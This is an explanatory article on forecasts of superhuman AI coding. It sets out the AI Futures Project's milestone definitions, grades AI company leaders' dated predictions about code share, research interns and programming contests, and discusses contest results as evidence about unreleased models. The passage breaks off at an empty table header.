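# Forecasts of superhuman AI coding ability, and how to judge them when the claims come from the developer

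## What is meant by a superhuman coder

A superhuman coder (SC) is a hypothetical AI system that does all the programming work of an AI company's best engineers, much faster and at much lower cost. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems gradually take over the work of building better AI systems. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, argued in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that AI capabilities could improve very quickly once AI research runs without people. The forecasters therefore wanted to predict when this would happen, and they did so in steps, first for coding and then for the rest of research.

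AI companies also make claims about how well their models program, often about models that outsiders cannot use. Several of these claims could be mistaken for announcements of a superhuman coder, or something close to one.

### The April 2025 definition

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) say a company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its computing power ("compute") could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. An agent is one running copy of the AI system, working through a task by itself. Research engineers write the code for experiments and training runs.

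A superhuman coder (SC) does the coding for AI research. It builds experiments, gets them to run, and fixes them when they break, while people decide which experiments are worth running. The definition is strict because it covers coding tasks in every researcher's area of expertise. Lifland and Jurkovic listed the gaps between the coding tests of early 2025 and this kind of work. An SC would have to change more than 20,000 lines of code in projects of over 500,000 lines, working from a vague description of the goal and without ready-made tests to show whether the code works. It would also have to handle several codebases that depend on each other, and do all this on an AI company's actual projects.

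The word "all" makes the definition of an SC much harder to meet. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, forecast that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time on software engineering (SWE) tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided that the results were easy and cheap to check and the tasks needed little original thinking. For a success rate of 90%, the forecast dropped to tasks that take a person hours or days. A system that met this forecast would be very impressive but would still fall well short of an SC.

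Speed means the time from the start of a task to its completion, not how fast the system produces text. The limit on compute rules out a system that programs superbly but costs so much that the company can afford only a few copies.

Take a company with 500 research engineers. With a superhuman coder it could run 15,000 agents on a twentieth of its compute, and a job that takes its best engineer 80 hours would take one agent 2 hours and 40 minutes. (The companion paper, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, multiplies the number of "human researchers" by 30 instead of the number of research engineers, so the count of agents would be higher at a company where researchers outnumber research engineers.)

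### Why the output does not multiply up

Fifteen thousand agents, each working 30 times as fast as a top engineer, would seem to supply the labour of 450,000 top engineers, or 900 times the original staff. The company's research would speed up by far less than 900 times, because writing code is only one part of research and faster coding does not shorten the other parts.

An experiment in AI research usually means training a model with some change to the method and checking whether the change helped. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes each experiment as requiring engineering work to implement the idea, compute to train the model, and more work to evaluate the result. Researchers can run only a limited number of experiments, and some are much better than others at picking useful ones, a skill called research taste. A superhuman coder removes most of the engineering time,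 but the training run takes just as long and people still have to choose the next experiment.

Suppose a project lasts ten weeks, with six spent coding and four spent waiting for results and deciding what they mean. If coding becomes 100 times faster, the six weeks shrink to a couple of working hours. The project then takes a little over four weeks, which is about 2.5 times as fast as before, and even infinitely fast coding could not bring it below four weeks.

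A company could do better by reorganising its work around the cheap labour, and Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate by how much. They assumed a speedup in coding of about 100 times, then guessed at the separate gains:

- *Concentrating compute on the most valuable project: 1.5 to 3 times.* Companies normally spread their chips over many teams, because one team would leave them idle while it wrote code. With near-instant coding, one team could keep them all busy.
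- *Redesigning experiments so that they need less compute: 1.2 to 2 times.*
- *Wasting less compute, for example by catching bugs before a run starts: 1.2 to 2 times.*
- *Running more elaborate experiments that test more at once: 1.1 to 1.5 times.*
- *Lack of diversity: a factor of 0.8 to 1, so a possible loss.* Thousands of copies of one system have the same blind spots.

The combined guesses gave 5.8 times, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. The forecasters settled on 5 and called it a guess. Nothing in the list is a measurement, so the precise figure is not very reliable. The gap between 100 and 5 is better supported, because experiments need compute and somebody has to choose them.

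### Automated coders and superhuman researchers

In December 2025, the forecasters replaced the SC with the automated coder (AC) as their main milestone in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025). An AC can replace a company's entire coding staff. The test is a thought experiment in which the company has no human coders and the AI can use 5% of the company's compute. The AI qualifies if the work would go as fast as it would with human coders who had no AI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say that a company has an AC when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

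A company could pass the test and keep every engineer, because engineers with AI may well get more done than AI alone. If a company dismissed half its engineers to save money, that would not show that it had an AC. The test is also imprecise, since many researchers write code and it is not obvious which of them count as coders.

The only reason given for the switch, in a footnote, is that the AC has a weaker efficiency requirement. In the original forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic treated the move from human cost and speed to the full 30-fold advantage as a separate stage. Lifland's median estimate for it was 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80% range from one month to four years. A date for the SC therefore combined uncertainty about when AI could do the work with uncertainty about when it could do so at enormous scale for little money. The AC is mostly about whether AI can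 do the work at all. It also suits the newer model better, because once AI has taken over coding in that model, the pace of research depends increasingly on compute and research taste, and further gains in coding matter less and less.

An automated coder (AC) would be far more capable than a good assistant. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's estimate that AI would be speeding up coding 20-fold when an AC arrives. The estimate is this high for a milestone based on parity with human staff probably because parity has to hold across the whole range of coding tasks, and a system that can cope with the hardest of them will already be extremely fast at the others. In the same update, Lifland called the superhuman coder (SC) "similar but somewhat stronger", so dates for the two milestones are not directly comparable. Agreeing on a definition does not settle much either, because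 people disagree wildly, as Lifland said in the AXRP interview, about how capable a system has to be to count as an automated or superhuman coder.

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a later milestone that also covers the research work the coding milestones leave to people, such as choosing experiments, setting priorities and interpreting results. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected this work to be harder to automate because there is less data to learn from and good research is harder to check than working code. They guessed that a SAR would speed up AI software progress by a factor of 25, compared with 5 for an SC. They also gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR. The 2025 model later dropped the 30-fold conditions from the SAR definition as well.

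| Milestone | Work it takes over | Standard it has to meet | Share of company compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All coding | As productive alone as the human coders would be without AI | 5% |
| Superhuman coder | All coding in AI research | 30 times the best engineer's speed, with 30 agents per research engineer | 5% |
| Superhuman AI researcher, April 2025 | Coding and the choice and interpretation of research | The best researcher's level, with the same 30-fold speed and numbers | 5% |
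| Superhuman AI researcher, December 2025 | The same | Research taste as good as if every researcher matched the best one, plus the AC standard for coding | 1%, and 5% for coding |

### Four claims that sound alike

The claim "Our model is the best competitive programmer in the world" is true if the model outscores every human entrant in programming contests under the same rules. Contest problems are short and self-contained, and a program marks the answers. A model could do this without ever having worked in a large codebase or on a badly described task, two things that Lifland and Jurkovic thought would take extra time to master.

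"AI writes 90% of our code" is true if a model wrote nine in ten of the lines that enter the company's codebase, regardless of who decided what to write or how much checking it took. A 90% share is possible whether output has grown a lot or not at all. If a team that used to write 100 lines a day now writes 10 and the AI writes 90, output has not changed. If the team still writes 100 and the AI adds 900, output has grown tenfold.

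Counting total code helps only partly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that coding agents had at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the eightfold increase in code. Kwa presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

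The phrase "automated research intern" describes a working relationship in which an AI system takes an assignment, works on it for a while and brings back a result for a supervisor to judge. A system qualifies if it can do this dependably with well-defined research tasks. Whoever claims that a system qualifies also has to state how long the tasks are, how often it succeeds and how much help it needs, because the word "intern" specifies none of these. An intern also differs in kind from an SC, since it may do some reading and analysis that the SC definition leaves out, while its coding may be slow, costly or patchy by the SC standard.

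An AI system is a superhuman coder (SC) only if it meets every part of the April 2025 definition at once. It must handle every kind of coding task in AI research, at the specified speed and with the specified number of agents, using 5% of compute. A contest medal or a count of merged lines leaves most of these requirements untested. Although an SC could write practically all of a company's code, an AI that does so isn't necessarily an SC.

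### Internal models

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading company would develop a superhuman coder internally, meaning a model it has trained and uses itself but has not released. They forecast internal development because a superhuman coder would speed up AI research as soon as the company's staff could use it. A public release months later would not add to that effect.

For the same reason, the forecasters had to make an adjustment because their evidence came from public models. They estimated that internal models were 1.2 months ahead of public ones, with an 80% range from about a week to six months. According to the AI Futures Project, for example, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, six weeks later. An outsider who tested the best public models in March was therefore testing the previous generation.

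Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* pointed out that if companies do not quickly deploy their most powerful systems externally, it could take longer to judge such predictions on public evidence. In the meantime, the developer is the main source of evidence for a claim, and sometimes the only one.

### Uplift and acceleration

Uplift is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it, but it can refer to speed or to value. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI tools had made them 3 times as fast at the median, but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value. People probably spend some of the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before.

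Kokotajlo and Lifland used a related measure, the AI R&D progress multiplier, for a whole company. If a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Like uplift, the multiplier compares work with AI to work without it at the same moment.

Acceleration is how many times faster a company's models improve now than they did earlier, judged by the models' results. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked for it in capability indices, which combine many tests into one score, and in time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on such an index and now gain 20, the acceleration is 2, whatever the cause.

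A jump in AI capability may have nothing to do with AI helping the developer's staff. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump that came with Mythos Preview and quotes Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and reported that they made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details are sensitive. The post names a larger training run as another likely factor. If both points are right, models improved much faster, and AI help explained little of the speedup.

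Uplift can also rise without lasting acceleration. The AI Futures Project found that it had overlooked this in its April 2025 forecast, where it implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the productivity of software research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so part of the extra effort only keeps progress from slowing. A shortage of compute for experiments has a similar effect.

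AI progress can accelerate before AI can replace every human coder. In its review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before full automation. A developer could therefore be right to say that it has no automated coder while its models are already improving much faster than before.

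## What AI developers have predicted, and what happened

In 2025 and 2026, leaders of AI companies made several dated predictions about AI's coding ability, and some of those dates have passed. They predicted contest wins, the share of code AI would write, and AI that could fill a particular job, so each prediction needs its own test. None of them predicted a superhuman coder as defined in April 2025. Their exact words also matter, because most of them were speaking without preparation and the press often reported stronger claims than they had made.

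| Date | Speaker | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | AI that works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Unsettled, for lack of a test |
| February 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | An OpenAI model perhaps first in competitive programming | End of 2025 | Roughly right |
| March 2025 | Kevin Weil, OpenAI | AI better than people at competitive programming | End of 2025 | Roughly right |
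| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writing 90% of the code | June to September 2025 | Missed worldwide, probably missed at Anthropic, true of some teams |
| April 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | AI writing most of Meta's code | April to October 2026 | Unsettled |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
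| Early 2026 | Dario Amodei | AI doing software engineering from end to end | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Open |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | About a 60% chance of an AI that builds its successor unaided | End of 2028 | Open |
| August 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |

### Winning at contests

In February 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's o3 model ranked 175th in the world in competitive programming and that an internal model ranked around 50th. He thought OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year. Weil, then the company's chief product officer, was more definite a month later on the YouTube programme *Overpowered*. According to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO, he expected AI to become permanently better than people at programming in 2025, at least by the standards of competitive programming. He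 added that people would still have to work out which problems were worth solving.

Both men were extending a trend they could already measure. OpenAI had placed its earlier o1 model at the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and o3 was already close to the top. The predictions were also clearly testable, because outsiders run the contests.

The predictions were roughly right. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems of the ICPC World Finals, a university contest in which the best human team solved 11, though a human programmer had beaten OpenAI's entry at a different contest that July. A strict grader could object that Altman was talking about a world ranking, which a single contest doesn't settle. One year's results also can't establish the "for good" part of the forecast.

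### "90 percent of the code"

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known prediction on 10 March 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said the world was three to six months away from a time when "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote practically all of it. Programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to existing code and judge whether the design was secure, so even if the whole prediction had come true on time, AI would have fallen well short of an automated coder.

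The forecast of 90% was due to come true between 10 June and 10 September 2025. Nobody can score the twelve-month part, because "may" could mean almost any probability. Fortune (2025) left out the "may" in a photo caption, which said Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing all code a year later.

Whether Amodei was right depends on whose code he meant by "the code". If he meant all the code in the world, he was wrong by a wide margin. Fortune understood him this way at the time and wrote of "all the code produced". The setting supports that reading, since Amodei was answering a question about what AI would do to jobs across the economy. When the six months were up, *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said That in Six Months AI Would Be Writing 90 Percent of Code* put the chance that he had been right at "essentially zero". It relied partly on research in which AI tools had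 slowed programmers down, which is weak evidence because a slower programmer may still have AI write every line. Figures from heavy users of AI are better evidence. *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Google's chief executive had said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. For the world as a whole to reach 90% by September 2025, AI would have had to write a larger share of the code at ordinary companies than at Anthropic itself.

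Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after the prediction, estimated that AI wrote something like 50% of the company's merged lines, meaning code that has entered a codebase other employees use. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. Including single-use scripts would have brought the company's total closer to 90%, but few people count such scripts when they talk about how much code an engineer writes. The estimate draws on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders cannot check it any more easily than what Amodei said.

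Amodei maintained that he had been right. In September 2025 he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", and that people thought the prediction had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was the case on many teams, but not uniformly.

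Redwood Research judged the prediction wrong even on this charitable reading, and was more concerned that Amodei had not admitted the miss than that he had been too optimistic. It guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months from the date of the prediction, or until some time between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic later reported a figure of over 80% of merged code for May 2026, so it is unclear whether the company had passed 90% by then.

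Redwood Research interpreted Amodei as giving a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and a 35% chance of falling short. The Redwood author had expected a miss and reckoned that he would have won a little over one bit from Amodei. A bit in this kind of scoring is a factor of two, so he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei gave it, or a little over 70%. The difference is real, but a single result of this size shouldn't change anyone's opinion of a forecaster by much.

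If "the code" meant the code of the heaviest AI users, the prediction came true. AI was writing about 90% of the code on some teams at Anthropic by October 2025, and in January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported claims by staff at Anthropic and OpenAI that AI wrote 100% of their code. One of these staff members was Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and expected most of the industry to see similar figures within months. But this reading makes the prediction very hard to get wrong, because someone who can choose the users after the deadline will nearly always find a team that meets the threshold.

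Amodei came close to this reading in early 2026, in an interview with Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The prediction had come true "at least at some places", he said, among them Anthropic and many users of its models. He also called it "a very weak criterion" and laid out a scale of harder ones:

- AI writes 90% of the lines, then all of them.
- AI does 90% of an engineer's tasks from end to end, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
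- AI does all of today's engineering tasks, while engineers move on to new ones.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Patel had pointed out that compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, in a sense already write all the lines of software, and that the gain in productivity is a separate question. Amodei agreed. His defence is fair on jobs, since he had said from the start that programmers would keep important parts of the work. It is much weaker on the 90% figure itself, because he did not limit it to some places in March 2025.

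In a forum discussion headed *Dario Amodei: "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code."*, one participant called the prediction "false in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. Another replied that lines are a bad measure of productivity but a fairly natural measure of an amount of code, and that Amodei had probably meant lines. The reply seems right, because Amodei was talking about who writes the code, and judging his prediction by a better measure would mean judging a different prediction.

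### The mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made several statements in early 2025 that are harder to grade. In January, he said on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* that Meta and its competitors would "probably" have an AI that year that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". Nolan also quoted him warning that it would be really expensive to run at first.

Later that month he softened the claim on Meta's earnings call. He said he expected 2025 to be the year when "it becomes possible to build" an AI agent with the coding and problem-solving abilities of a good mid-level engineer (Meta, 2025, transcript). He also told analysts not to expect an AI engineer that was "extremely widely deployed, changing all of development" in 2025, according to Investment Wiki's *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2024 Q4*. The three remarks are compatible, because a company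 can have a system that it cannot yet afford to use widely, but they would lead a listener to expect quite different things by December.

At the end of April he also predicted, in an interview with Patel titled *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code, and write it better than a very good engineer on the team. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* accused him of moving the goalposts. That is a little harsh, since a share of code and an engineer's level of ability are different things and he could have meant both predictions to stand. But the later date did take attention away from the earlier one.

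A fair test of whether AI can do a mid-level engineer's job would be to give it the tasks that such engineers at Meta get, for several months, and compare the results. Zuckerberg proposed no test, and Meta's figures are not a substitute for one. On the earnings call of 28 January 2026, finance chief Susan Li reported that output per engineer had risen by 30% since the beginning of 2025 (Meta, 2026). She said most of the growth came from coding agents, with a big jump in the last quarter, and that the heaviest users of AI coding tools had raised their output by 80% in a year. A company with an ample supply of AI mid-level engineers would presumably have gained more than 30%. But Zuckerberg had said that the first ones would be expensive and not widely deployed, so a modest gain doesn't refute him. The output figures don't settle the April prediction either, since they don't show how much of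 the code AI wrote.

Zuckerberg told employees on 2 July 2026 that agent development over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", as quoted in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta's AI agent progress is slower than expected*. He was talking about 2026, so the remark doesn't show whether what he said in January 2025 was right. He made it at an internal meeting, and it became public because Reuters heard a recording, which Paul and Rozen reported the same day in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. A record built from public statements will tend to miss admissions like this one.

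### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company's leaders expressed different degrees of confidence. Altman called both goals "plausible" on the stream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a post the next day, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he called them "internal goals" and warned that "we may totally fail at this goal". Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave the same dates in what The Information described as a "very specific prediction". Altman's disclaimer would have made it easy for OpenAI to excuse a failure, without stopping the company from presenting a success as a promise it had kept.

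OpenAI described the intern in different ways over the following year. Altman wrote in his post that it would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips used for AI. In March 2026, according to The Decoder, Pachocki described it as a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days". He did not yet trust AI to "take the reins and design the whole thing". In July, The Information asked Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, about progress towards the goal. He used a different standard, saying that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern.

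On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition no longer mentions GPUs. It also doesn't specify a success rate, a limit on how much help the system may need, or how many of the tasks must be that long.

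Some of the evidence OpenAI published with the claim concerns shorter work, such as tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. More than half of the agents' successes on those tasks needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those with an uncertain outcome. These results are compatible with the claim, because the definition allows for human direction, but they don't show how reliably the system handles work that takes several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Outsiders can't repeat the grading, so they have to rely on OpenAI's word that it met the goal, under a definition that is easy to satisfy.

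OpenAI was fairly restrained about what the milestone meant. It called its measurement efforts preliminary, expected research as a whole to speed up less than its individual figures suggested, and said that people still set the priorities and judged the results. Some coverage went further. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a day. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) presented this as more than three days of research output for every day that the human researchers work. But an agent that runs for eight hours and achieves nothing still adds a workday to the count. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* was more careful and took the figure to show how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

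The March 2028 goal could run into the same difficulty because its meaning is still shifting. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by then "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The Decoder described the goal as a group of agents that independently tackles complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry. In September 2026 OpenAI described a researcher that works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Kahn expected it to set its own research questions with less human input. A system that chose its own questions well would be close to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), while a closely supervised one might be little more than a better intern. An outsider could judge in 2028 whether OpenAI had met the goal only if the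 company picked one of these meanings and published a test beforehand.

### Predictions that have not come due

Amodei's later forecast comes closest to describing an automated coder. In the early 2026 interview, he told Patel that AI would be able to do coding from end to end in one or two years, with a small allowance for unforeseeable events such as a war over Taiwan. On his own scale, this probably means all of today's software engineering tasks. He was more confident about coding than about science or novels because a program can check whether code works. By the same reasoning, failures should appear first in the parts of engineering that are hard to check.

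In May 2026 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. This would take more than superhuman coding ability, since the AI would also have to choose and interpret the research. A stated probability is much more useful than "may" or "probably", but a single forecast of 60% is almost impossible to refute, because Clark also gave about a 40% chance that no such system would exist by then.

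Musk, who heads xAI, made the broadest claim in August 2026. According to Business Today, he wrote on X that by the end of the next year AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". He was replying to Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, who had been discussing whether AI agents could find and exploit security holes by themselves. Taken literally, Musk's claim will be wrong if a person still beats every AI at even one digital task at the end of 2027. He didn't say whether "superhuman" means better than the best person or better than most, and he set no limit on cost. His claim could therefore come true without a superhuman coder, which has to be fast and cheap as well as good.

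### How far the record can be trusted

The developers' predictions were most accurate for contests, where they could see the trend in their own results and someone else did the scoring. They were too early in predicting how much of the world's code AI would write. That share depends on what millions of programmers and their employers do, as well as on the models, and Amodei himself told Patel that large companies adopt new tools many months later than individual developers and start-ups. There is no verdict on the predictions about job titles that both sides would accept. Predictions of a superhuman coder fall between these cases. The term is defined much more exactly than "mid-level engineer" or "research intern", but the test would have to take place inside the company.

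AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades 11 public predictions. Five had been settled by early September 2026, and one of those had come true. It counts Amodei's 90% prediction as a miss and marks a forecast of a superhuman coder, which is still open, as "on track".

A score of one in five is weak evidence of how often such forecasts come true. Even if the five were a random sample from a large number of forecasts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 72%. They are not a random sample, because the site collects "the loudest public predictions", and bold claims get more attention than cautious ones. Predictions with short deadlines also come due first, so any early tally will include many claims from people who expected very fast progress.

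Only three of the five predictions came from heads of AI companies: Amodei's, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. All three count as misses. If such predictions were no better than coin tosses, three misses in a row would still happen one time in eight. The three also share a date and much of their reasoning, so a single mistake about how quickly AI would spread in 2025 could have made them all wrong. The one correct prediction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the developers, who had bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

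The record justifies some skepticism about dates that a chief executive gives in an interview, especially for changes across the whole economy. It is less relevant to a developer's published measurements. After grading Amodei's forecasting, Redwood Research advised against trusting his spoken figures much, but said it believed specific and precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, because more safeguards against falsehood apply there. It also asked developers for more predictions, with clear criteria and deadlines of three to twelve months, about which engineering tasks AI will do on its own and how much it will speed up the company's engineers. A few years of such predictions would give a much better idea of how far to trust each company's dates.

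## Programming contests as a public test of unreleased models

Programming contests let outsiders test a model that only its developer can use. The organisers write new problems, so the answers can't be in the model's training data, and their software checks whether each submitted program works. Some of the world's best programmers attempt the same problems at the same time. The company keeps the model on its own computers and doesn't have to identify it. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* noted that OpenAI had not revealed which model it entered in the July 2025 finals, run by the Japanese contest site AtCoder.

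Programming contests score only the finished program. A company could enter one copy of a model or ten thousand, running on a few chips or a whole data centre, and the scoreboard would not show the difference. The strength of a result as evidence therefore depends a lot on what the company disclosed about how it ran the model.

### How a contest rating works

Codeforces, the site on which OpenAI measured its o1 and o3 models, rates competitors much as chess federations rate players. Suppose competitor A has rating R_A and competitor B has rating R_B. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the estimated chance that A finishes above B is

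P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of finishing ahead of the other. A lead of 200 points raises the chance to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. A rating combines results from many contests, so one lucky day has little effect on it.

The paper gave o3 a rating of 2724, at the 99.8th percentile, based on past contests rather than live ones. OpenAI had the model solve the problems from 12 contests held in late 2023 and 2024, all later than o3's training data. It then worked out where o3 would have placed in each contest and chose the rating that best fitted those places.

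The figure depends on several of OpenAI's choices. It gave o3 ten submissions per problem and checked each against the full set of tests, whereas human contestants see only preliminary test results during a contest. It left out one contest because a problem was inconvenient to grade. Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, but OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem, which it thought lowered the rating. OpenAI also had o3 produce 1,162 candidate solutions per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 were correct, but the first one submitted was among them. The rating therefore applies to o3 used with this procedure, and a single answer from o3 would have been much less likely to solve a problem like that one.

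OpenAI explained these choices, and they don't all favour o3. The rating is still weaker evidence than a ranking in a live contest, because OpenAI selected the contests, did the grading and could see the result before deciding whether to publish it. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test, since o3 was unreleased. A company that publicly enters a live contest has to commit to taking part before its staff have seen the problems.

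A version of OpenAI's o1 tuned for programming reached the 98th percentile in simulated Codeforces contests, but only the 49th when it competed live in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. Much of the gap is probably due to stronger competitors at the IOI, since countries send their best pupils there, while anyone can join Codeforces. A percentile is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who else competed.

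### AtCoder and the ICPC in 2025

The AtCoder World Tour Finals have an algorithm division, where programs must compute exact answers, and a heuristic division, where the problem has no perfect answer and programs compete for the highest score. OpenAI entered only the heuristic division in 2025. Its models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

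Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, finalists had ten hours for one problem and had to wait five minutes between submissions. The final ranking used fresh inputs, so a contestant gained nothing by tuning a program to the provisional scores. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee known as Psyho, won with about 1.81 trillion points. The AI scored about 1.65 trillion and beat the other 11 finalists. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* reported that Dębiak finished 9.5% ahead of the AI.

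Two months later, OpenAI did better at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where its system solved all 12 problems in five hours. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to AINews, and a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, OpenAI said it received the same PDF of problems as the students and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge. Willison (2025), citing an OpenAI researcher, added that the models could run code but had no internet access.

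GPT-5, which was already on sale, solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems, matching the best human team. An experimental model solved the last and hardest one after nine submissions. OpenAI's perfect score is therefore weaker evidence about its unreleased technology than it suggests.

In December 2025 an AI agent built entirely on public models won a smaller AtCoder contest, a four-hour heuristic event, finishing ahead of 804 people. The agent was entered by Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reported that it ran on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which cost about $1,300 to use. The win alone could make the agent look stronger than its record, since it had placed between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests and its overall rating corresponded to 66th place among active users.

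### The AtCoder finals of July 2026

A year after its narrow loss, OpenAI won both divisions. The heuristic contest again had one problem, this time spread over two days, and the organisers chose a problem meant to suit people. Dębiak said that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed, in comments to Understanding AI, that people would have needed at least a few more days of work to catch up, but said he couldn't be precise. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* barred submissions from 22:00 to 08:00. If OpenAI's system kept computing through the night, it had a large advantage over people who needed to sleep.

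The algorithm contest lasted seven hours and had five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*). OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, and none of the 12 human finalists solved problem C or problem E.

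The AI solved problem C, which no human finalist solved, about as quickly as the easier A and B. Problem D took it around three hours and several failed attempts, while the runner-up must have solved D to reach 4,300 points. The AI was stronger overall, but a problem's difficulty for people didn't always match its difficulty for the AI.

| Event | Compute | Attempts | Human help | What the organisers checked |
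|---|---|---|---|---|
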